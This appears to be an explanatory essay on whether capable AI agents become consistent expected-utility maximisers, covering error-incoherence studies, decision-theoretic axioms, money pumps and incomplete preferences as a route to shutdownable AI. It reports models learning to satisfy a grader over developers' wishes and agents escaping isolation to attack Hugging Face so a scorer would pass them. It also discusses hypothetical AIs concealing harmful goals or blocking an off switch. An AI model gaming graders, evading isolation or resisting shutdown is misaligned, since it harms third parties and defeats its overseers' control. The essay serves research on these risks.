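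To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it was fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. They calculated an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible positions.

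Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers chose the questions so that only blatant contradictions would count, and they acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut answer resembles what companies train their models to say. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model is coherent in general.

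Models that researchers had given a small amount of extra training on narrow material, to study misbehaviour, did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often claimed to be Hitler, but was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

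A model that answers inconsistently across repeats is not always less capable. The insecure-code model had also become worse at arithmetic, with its score on a test of school problems falling from 94% to 78%. But the Hitler model, which contradicted itself about who it was, scored 95%, slightly above the model from which the researchers had made it. Solving these problems requires repeatable arithmetic, but apparently not a stable self-description.

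### From test questions to superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence about the way much more powerful systems will fail. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident could kill many people, but nobody would have to outwit a machine that was trying to cause it.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* rejects the inference that a model with high error-incoherence won't coherently act against people's interests. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of only 0.000001, which has an error-incoherence of almost 1. Such scattered errors show at most that the model doesn't work against its makers in the same way each time on the tasks in the test. A system that concealed a harmful goal would try to do well on those tasks, and its remaining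 errors could be as random as any other system's.

A commenter on the critique offers a better argument for the inference. If a system is very good at achieving things in general but has the wrong objective, its failures should be consistent, because it can identify what would serve that objective and has little reason to choose at random. A well-known game-playing program failed this way. Its designers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. On this argument, scattered failures suggest that a system's abilities have not exceeded its grasp of what people want. The commenter still considers the results only very slight evidence that highly capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming.

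That seems about right. The results describe models from 2025 on tasks with known targets, and nobody has tested the argument linking scattered errors on such tasks to the absence of a hidden goal. The author who suggested the narrower name agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

### Errors that attempts share

Hägele and colleagues themselves describe a situation in which most of a model's error would be consistent. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks because the training objective matched the intended one. But if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will get better at delivering it. Variance and the first gap will shrink towards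 zero, and the second gap will make up most of the remaining error.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark's team trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

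The researchers applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also grew on average during training, while behaviour in conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little.

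If a broken promise counts as an error of 1 and a kept one as 0, error-incoherence in this example would fall from 0.60 in the early version to 0.13 in the late one for the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion. (These two figures are illustrative and do not come from Højmark and colleagues.) The late version mostly fails in the same way, apparently for the same reason. The experiment planted false beliefs in models that had no safety training, so it doesn't show how often released models break promises. It does show that more training can make errors more consistent when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

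Different models can also share errors, which a measure that examines one model at a time will miss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Averaging removes scattered errors but not shared ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

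Greater consistency does not always make a model safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models repeated known medical mistakes when the same clinical situation appeared in a different form. Among models with equal medical knowledge, those that applied concepts more consistently across related questions repeated the mistakes more often. However, an individual model was no more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently.

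Agents that can communicate may come to share an error that few would have made alone. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks, and their common aim was to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway.

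Error-incoherence can't be calculated from the attack, because the agents were not making independent attempts at one problem. They read one another's messages and divided up the work, and the 1,200 don't include agents that never found the message board. But the attack is hard to describe as a series of unrelated accidents, since hundreds of agents worked for days towards something their developers did not want. Tests that run each attempt in isolation can't detect this kind of consistency, because it arises only when the agents are in contact.

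## Choice consistency: what decision theory requires

Checking whether an agent's choices fit together requires comparing its choices between different options, not just its repeated answers to one question. Decision theorists have identified exactly which conditions an agent's preferences must meet to fit a ranking or a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the best-known list, of four conditions called axioms, in 1944. The axioms apply to preferences between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

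### The four axioms

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone has incomplete preferences if she can't say whether she would rather be a nurse or a violinist, but doesn't think the two are equally good. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires completeness, though preferences are automatically complete if preferring an option just means choosing it.

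Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The traveller violated it when she chose Bangkok over Amsterdam, Cardiff over Bangkok and Amsterdam over Cardiff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness and transitivity are all an agent needs to rank a finite set of options.

Continuity requires that if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The traveller who was indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff satisfied this axiom. Someone violates it if she considers an outcome so terrible that she would refuse any chance of it, however small, in exchange for a modest gain. Many people think they feel this way about risking death for $10. The encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick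 up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car.

Independence means that when two lotteries share a possible outcome with the same probability, that outcome should not affect which lottery the agent prefers. Suppose the traveller prefers a trip to Cardiff to a trip to Bangkok. A coin toss decides each of two raffles, and both give her a toaster on tails. On heads, one gives her the Cardiff trip and the other gives her the Bangkok trip. She should prefer the raffle with the Cardiff trip, regardless of how much she wants the toaster.

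The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate this seemingly obvious requirement. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the lottery she has chosen.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
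| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because they don't want to risk a certain $2,400 for an extra $100. They also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because they may well win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery they choose. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. No utility function fits both preferences, because after we cancel the shared part, they require

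0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

0.34 × u($2,400) < 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

People with these preferences may still be able to rank all four lotteries from best to worst. Their choices can therefore be consistent in the weaker sense of fitting one ranking, while failing to maximize expected utility. Many of these people see nothing irrational in their preferences even after someone explains the conflict.

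### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

The traveller's preferences illustrate how the proof works. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff, her favourite city, and Amsterdam, her least favourite, is as good as Bangkok. For her, it is the lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. Now offer her a ticket with an equal chance of Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the matching lottery makes the ticket no better or worse. The new ticket gives her Cardiff with a probability of

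½ × ¾ = ⅜

and Amsterdam otherwise. This step assumes that only the final probabilities matter to her, and not whether the organisers hold one draw or two. Any other ticket reduces in the same way to some chance of Cardiff and some chance of Amsterdam. She prefers whichever ticket gives her the better chance of Cardiff, and that chance is the ticket's expected utility.

The proof constructs the utility function from her preferences, so the theorem does not explain why she prefers Cardiff. It shows only that she acts *as if* she were maximizing expected utility. She might calculate, follow habits or take advice. A machine that looked up every answer in a printed table would also satisfy the axioms if the answers were consistent. We therefore cannot infer that an agent contains a utility function, or anything else resembling a goal, just because it satisfies the axioms.

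The axioms also don't require good goals. David Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, and an agent with that preference could satisfy all four axioms. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using representation theorems to test and train language models, but warns that a model could pass every test while its beliefs and utility function were both "terrible".

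Beliefs matter because people rarely know the probabilities when they make real choices. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to judge how likely a storm is. For such cases, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy his longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities, which most theorists interpret as the agent's beliefs. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely.

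### Testing a finite number of choices

The theorems concern preferences over an enormous range of options, most of which nobody will ever offer the agent. An observer sees only a few choices, and some axioms can't be tested with these at all. Continuity, for example, has no implications for a finite collection of options, as Andrews points out. But in 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that applies to a finite record of purchases.

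Suppose a shopper has €12 to spend on coffee and tea each week. In the first week, a coffee costs €2 and a tea €1, and she buys 5 coffees and 2 teas. In the second week the prices are the other way round, and she buys 2 coffees and 5 teas. Each basket costs the full €12. But in the first week, the basket she would later buy cost only €9:

2 × €2 + 5 × €1 = €9

In the first week, a shopper spent €12 on 5 coffees and 2 teas when she could have bought a different basket of coffees and teas for €9, so she apparently preferred the first basket. In the second week, she spent €12 on the other basket, although 5 coffees and 2 teas now cost €9. If more of either drink is always better, no ranking of the baskets fits both purchases. Whichever basket she likes better, there was a week when she could have bought it and had €3 left for more drinks.

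The condition she violates is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A purchase reveals that the shopper likes the basket she bought at least as much as any other she could have afforded. These comparisons can form chains, in which she likes the first basket at least as much as the second, the second at least as much as the third, and so on. A shopper violates the axiom if she buys the last basket in a chain when the first would have cost less than she spent. Afriat proved that a record of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if it fits some utility function on which more is always better. Without a requirement like "more is better", every record would fit some utility function, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything.

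Afriat's theorem also gives a simple algebraic test. The purchases fit a utility function if we can find a utility *u* for each basket and a positive number *λ* for each week that satisfy the following inequality for every pair of weeks. Roughly, *λ* is how much an extra euro would have been worth to her that week.

*u*(other basket) − *u*(basket bought) ≤ *λ* × (cost of other basket − amount spent)

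For this shopper, the bracket is 9 − 12 = −3 in both weeks, so

*u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −3*λ*₁

*u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −3*λ*₂

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible because *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both positive. If she had bought 2 coffees and 8 teas when tea was cheap, and 8 coffees and 2 teas when coffee was cheap, there would be no contradiction, because the other basket would have cost €18 each time and she couldn't have afforded it.

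A test that everyone either passes or fails treats a small slip and a wild inconsistency alike. Afriat later introduced a measure of degree, the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. It counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In this case,

CCEI = 9 / 12 = 0.75

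A fully consistent shopper scores 1. Roughly, this shopper's choices count as consistent only if we allow that she might waste a quarter of her budget.

The index can give inconsistent choices a perfect score of 1. If she buys 4 coffees and 4 teas in the second week, her choices are still inconsistent, because that basket would have cost exactly €12 in the first week, when she rejected it, and her first basket still cost only €9 in the second week. But even the smallest cut in the budget makes the new basket unaffordable in the first week, which removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem, because exact ties then almost never happen. He also discusses alternatives that measure how much money someone could extract from the agent. These detect every violation, but they can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly.

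A high score may also reflect an easy test. With these two sets of prices, the shopper contradicts herself only if she spends at least two-thirds of her money on the more expensive drink in both weeks, and more than two-thirds in at least one of them. A shopper who divided her money at random would pass eight times in nine. A test needs more goods and more sets of prices to detect random choices reliably. Andrews notes that such tests are much cheaper to run on language models than on people.

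### Noise and circular preferences

Inconsistent choices need not come from inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the better option in each pair only 90% of the time, perhaps because she is tired. Her choices form a circle if she slips on A and C alone, or if she gets that pair right and slips on both of the others. If her slips are independent, the probability is

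0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

So 9% of her triples contain a cycle, although her ranking never changes. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples, and so looks transitive in the other 75%. A consistency score means little until we know what random answers would score. This applies to studies such as *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which reports how often language models' decisions satisfy the four axioms.

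Repeating the questions separates noise from circular preference. The table compares these two choosers with a third, who actually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who also answers by mistake 10% of the time. The last column shows the results when each question is asked three times and the more common answer is used.

| Chooser | Cycles with one answer per pair | Cycles with the majority of three answers |
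|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 10% slips | 9% | 2.7% |
| Circular preferences, 10% slips | 73% | 92% |
| Random | 25% | 25% |

Repeating the questions removes most of the cycles caused by slips and makes the genuine ones easier to identify. An observer who asks each question only once can easily mistake slips for circular preferences. If one triple in a hundred involved a genuinely circular preference and the rest came from the first chooser, more than nine in ten of the observed cycles would be caused by slips.

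Real slips are probably not independent. People confuse similar options more often than very different ones, and someone who remembers her last answer may repeat a mistake. Even so, repeating the questions distinguishes two failures that need different remedies. More care or an average over several attempts would help the first chooser, but would only make the second's choices more reliably circular.

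### Redescribing the options

All these tests assume that the observer knows when two options are the same. A contradiction arises only when the same option appears more than once, so anyone can remove the contradiction by claiming that the option was different the second time.

Sometimes this claim is obviously right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and her host eats the other. She takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the large apple and the small one, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a circle only if we describe them just by the fruit she takes. Taking a large apple and leaving her host a small one is a different outcome from taking a large apple and leaving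 him an orange.

However, the same move can make any agent's behaviour count as consistent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah takes the most extreme case, in which the options are whole histories of the world, including everything the agent does. He assigns a history a utility of 1 if the agent acts in it exactly as it actually would, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the maximum utility whatever happens, so it maximizes expected utility. This is true even of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Since no history occurs twice, no later choice can expose an inconsistency.

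Shah concludes that maximizing some utility function doesn't imply that a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that this is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One possible connection is that strange utility functions are unlikely in practice. AI Impacts imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball when it costs anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls. If the creature became more consistent, it would more likely settle on a price of about twelve than come to want some exact sequence of red and blue balls. That seems plausible for an agent that already wants ordinary things, but it is a claim about how agents change, which no representation theorem implies.

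### Broome's answer and its cost

The philosopher John Broome wants to limit which redescriptions count. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. If staying at home counts as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, his preferences fit a ranking:

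home (not cowardly) > Rome > mountaineering > home (cowardly)

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences fit a ranking too. Any other circular preferences would also fit one, so transitivity would rule out nothing.

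Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version of his solution, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both versions give the same results. Cowardice makes an outcome worse, so Maurice may count staying at home as two different outcomes, and his preferences are transitive. The presence of Volkswagen shares doesn't affect the return on Fiat, so Herb's preferences are circular and irrational.

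The drawback is that rationality can no longer consist of consistency alone. Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Many people interpret decision theory this way. If Broome is right, this position is unstable, because applying even the simplest axiom requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. He concludes that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences.

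Those judgements can be hard to make. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice would feel silly, rather than cowardly, if he turned down the mountains and then watched a documentary about them at home. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the two evenings, it is unclear why Herb's hatred isn't a good enough reason too. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that ignores something he cares about.

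Others have tried to avoid this cost. James Dreier would ask Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home *as it is when the alternative is Rome*. If Maurice prefers staying at home, his ranking is consistent. Filipović objects that Herb could have a matching set of hypothetical preferences, so he would pass as well. Mamou argues that decision theory applies only after someone has described the options, and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. On this view, Maurice must settle on one description, and a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable. But Herb does care which shares are on offer beside Fiat, so Mamou's view excludes him only if the separate theory does, and nobody has produced that theory. Filipović suggests giving up fine redescription and accepting that transitivity is a requirement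 in only some areas of life.

Anyone who tests an agent for consistency has to decide, knowingly or not, what counts as the same option. Andrews treats differently worded versions of one problem as the same, so he counts a language model as inconsistent if its answer changes with the wording. He does not require a model to have the same preferences when it plays different roles, such as a forecaster and an investor. Both decisions are sensible, but neither follows from the axioms.

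Broome's limit seems necessary for calling Herb irrational, since that takes some view of what is worth caring about, but it isn't needed to predict his choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible limit, a trade-off between how well a description fits an agent's preferences and how simple it is. An observer could fix the descriptions in advance and test how well they predict new choices. If distinguishing the two kinds of Fiat purchase correctly predicts Herb's next ten trades, he has an odd but stable taste, but if every new trade needs another distinction, the utility function only records his past choices.

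## The argument that capable agents cannot afford inconsistent choices

The axioms of expected utility theory describe a consistent agent, but they give no reason to expect a capable agent to be one. The usual reason is that inconsistency is expensive. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008) he added that any system with goals would be driven to model its own workings and improve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, developed the point about inconsistency in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The argument runs roughly as follows:

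- An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, a course of action that another available one beats by the agent's own standards.
- Very capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
- So very capable agents act as if they maximize expected utility.

The argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about what an agent wants or how it works, so it would apply even to machines nobody has built yet. Critics have disputed both premises.

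### Three fruits and ten pennies

In an example from AI Impacts, a shopper prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and ten pennies, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for the one she prefers to it. A dealer makes her three offers.

| Offer | She hands over | She receives | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and a penny | quince | 9 |
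| 2 | quince and a penny | pear | 8 |
| 3 | pear and a penny | apple | 7 |

She now has the apple she started with and is three pennies poorer. After two more rounds she has one penny left. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Her strategy is dominated, because she could have refused every offer and kept the apple and all ten pennies. The pennies can stand for anything she values, including the time she spends swapping fruit. Any consistent ranking would protect her, including all six ways to rank three fruits without ties, so the argument doesn't determine which fruit she should like best.

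Looking ahead seems to protect her too. Suppose the dealer announces all three offers in advance and will stop trading as soon as she refuses one. She knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers an apple to a pear. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with an apple in the end. She would rather keep the quince, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer then means paying one penny to go home with a quince, which she prefers to the apple she had.

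Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works even on people who plan ahead. Philosophers had found such pumps before, but those relied on a doubtful assumption: that the shopper would still trust herself to choose rationally in situations she could reach only by choosing irrationally. The newer pump avoids this because, at every step, the choice she would make ends the trading. With the same fruit, it could go like this:

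1. The dealer offers to let her leave with her own apple for a penny.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap the apple for a pear, and she leaves with the pear if she accepts.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap the apple for a quince, and she leaves with whichever she chooses.

She would take the quince at the last step, so at the second step she would be choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. At the first step, she is therefore choosing between a pear and an apple that costs a penny, and she pays the penny. If she had refused all three offers, she would have ended up with the same apple without paying.

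She could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, but at the last step she would then have to turn down a quince that she prefers to her apple. So she must either lose money or act against one of her circular preferences.

The pumps for the other axioms vary in quality. Yudkowsky describes one for people with preferences like those Allais found, which violate independence. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether she gets to play, and a switch determines whether she plays for the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, this setting gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and the other gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to change it. If she wins the toss, she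 prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to change it back. If she loses, she has still wasted the first penny.

This simple version works only on someone who doesn't plan ahead. If she expected to change the setting back, she would leave the switch alone and keep her pennies, although she would end up with the gamble she liked less before the toss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the whole approach against the standard objections. He claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but has a weaker argument for continuity.

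*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) argues that there may be no money pump for agents that violate continuity. Someone who violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, a 1% chance, or any other chance, however small. That may be unwise, but each penny reduces her risk, so she never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that such preferences make an agent easy to exploit. A swindler could promise infinite benefits for £100, but an agent that cared about infinite benefits would ask whether the £100 had a better chance of producing them elsewhere.

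### Does a theorem support the argument?

Yudkowsky sees these examples as illustrations of a large family of mathematical results. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes their general form, in which an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim proves it.

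The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with expected utility, without involving losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. For example, suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back exactly $1. This is a good reason to make her probabilities add up to 100%, but it doesn't limit what she may want.

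The most relevant result is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thinks provides the real argument. A policy specifies what an agent will do after each thing it might observe. Roughly, the theorem states that no other policy dominates an agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will follow a dominated policy.

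Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences might therefore escape those pumps as well.

Thornley is right about the theorems, but an argument can work without being a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that a money pump could justify the missing axiom. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction suited him and expect the agent not to object.

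### The nurse and the violinist

For example, the person who can't decide whether to be a nurse or a violinist might have three options: a nursing job with a €100 signing bonus (A), the same job without the bonus (A−), and a place in an orchestra (B). She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them.

If she valued A and B exactly equally, taking away the bonus would make her prefer the orchestra. When a small improvement or loss still leaves her without a preference between them, her preferences have a gap.

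Suppose she has an offer of A. A recruiter proposes to swap it for B, and she might agree, since she doesn't prefer A to B. He then proposes to swap B for A−, and she might agree again, since she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she accepts both swaps, she has given up €100 for nothing. Gustafsson discusses a pump of this kind, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

Unlike in the fruit pump, her preferences here allow her to make both swaps but don't require her to make either. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up A, she refuses A− and stays with the orchestra.

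Thornley argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that she knows which swaps are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did. Then she must have turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, but she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. So when she turned down X, all her later options were worse, and she would have foreseen this and kept X. The shopper with circular preferences, by contrast, can avoid her loss only by turning down a fruit she prefers.

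The policy makes her choices depend on her past. If the recruiter had offered her only A− or B, she could have taken either, but after turning down A she must take B. Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still ahead should affect a rational choice. This has some appeal as a principle of rationality, because it seems odd that a job she can no longer have should make a difference. But it is much weaker as a prediction about capable machines, since a machine can remember what it has turned down.

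Yudkowsky objected that a rock never follows a dominated strategy either, because it has no preferences, and he asked for a concrete case in which a powerful agent behaves incoherently without being dominated. Thornley answered that a rock could count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete, and that an arbitrarily powerful agent could have gaps in its preferences like the one between A and B. That answers the logical point, but Yudkowsky's request is harder to meet, because the woman who gives up A for the orchestra and then refuses A− makes the same choices as someone who simply liked the orchestra best.

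### Do the gaps last?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. Their example is of two people who must agree on a pizza, but the argument also applies to the jobs.

Suppose that tomorrow an agency will toss a coin. On heads, it will give the woman A− and offer to swap it for B. On tails, it will give her B and offer to swap it for A. If she never swaps without a definite preference, she will refuse in both cases and end up with an even chance of A− or B. If she instead commits tonight to accepting either swap, she will have an even chance of A or B. Her chance of joining the orchestra is the same, but she now gets the bonus if she becomes a nurse.

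The trick also works when the chances are unequal, if she randomizes. Suppose the agency gives her B 80% of the time and A− the other 20%. She commits to always trading A− for B, and to trading B for A a quarter of the time. Then 20% of cases move from A− to B and 20% move from B to A, so her chance of B stays at 80%. The other 20% is now A instead of A−.

Thornley replied that the gain comes from replacing a bad rule of choice, and that the agent can keep her preferences. She should rule out any series of swaps if a better series is available, and choose freely among the rest. If she can foresee which swaps will be offered, she will make the profitable ones without a complete ranking of her options. If she can't, she will never know what she missed, so the loss gives her no reason to change. Wentworth objected that real agents usually expect opportunities without knowing which will come.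 Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain opportunity as a gamble and compare it with other gambles in the usual way.

The coin toss has only four possible plans, so it is easy to see what each side gets right.

| On heads, swap A− for B? | On tails, swap B for A? | Even chance of | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A− or B | none |
| yes | yes | B or A | A, B, A− |
| yes | no | B either way | B, A, A− |
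| no | yes | A− or A | A, A−, B |

Refusing both swaps fits no ranking, because it would make A− at least as good as B and B at least as good as A, although she prefers A to A−. It is also the only dominated plan. Each of the other three plans fits a complete ranking, so if she plans for both cases in advance and avoids the dominated plan, she will behave as if she had complete preferences. Her actual preferences don't determine which of the three she should choose. If she waits until she knows how the coin landed, refusing the swap is no mistake by her own standards, since she has no preference between the two jobs in front of her.

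Sami Petersen made the case for incomplete preferences more precise in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent following his rule chooses among the plans that are acceptable now, but rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proved that this agent never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Its preferences may have gaps, but they must not contain a cycle in which it strictly prefers at least one option to the next.

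Petersen also asked whether the rule gradually closes the gaps, as each choice restricts later ones. He thinks it doesn't when the agent can foresee its options. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. Its destination is now predictable, but it had no preference when it started and might go to the water next time.

Unforeseen options can close some gaps. If the woman has turned down A for the orchestra and A− then appears unexpectedly, she can no longer choose it. Petersen proved that this process has a limit when the options fall into groups and the agent can rank options within a group but can't compare options from different groups. If the options are nursing, orchestra and teaching jobs, for instance, she will always be free to choose among at least three, the best in each group.

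This dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can switch off. An AI that ranked every outcome would probably care about when people pressed the off switch, which would give it a reason to interfere. An AI with no preference about the timing might have no such reason. Wentworth worries that once the AI has chosen a plan, it will behave as though its preferences were complete. If it picks a plan in which nobody presses the switch, it may stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further rules to prevent this, and that the gaps in the AI's preferences are meant to keep it from caring about the timing when it chooses its plan.

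Wentworth and Petersen eventually agreed on much of what was at stake, but they didn't settle their disagreement. Wentworth's main question is whether a capable agent in a world full of opportunities would still show a gap in its actual behaviour. Petersen's theorems show that this is possible, but not that training would produce such an agent or preserve its gaps.

### What inconsistency costs

Capable agents might keep some inconsistencies even if every one exposed them to loss. Bales accepts that engineering and competition would put some pressure on AI systems to become consistent, but he thinks perfect consistency has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems to.

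Inconsistent preferences do no harm if nobody exploits them. To use the shopper as a money pump, the dealer has to know her tastes, want her money and have a quince to trade. He could also cheat her by selling her a rotten apple. Fraud, threats and better information all work even on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Bales points out that many companies let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, and that these companies still survive in highly competitive markets.

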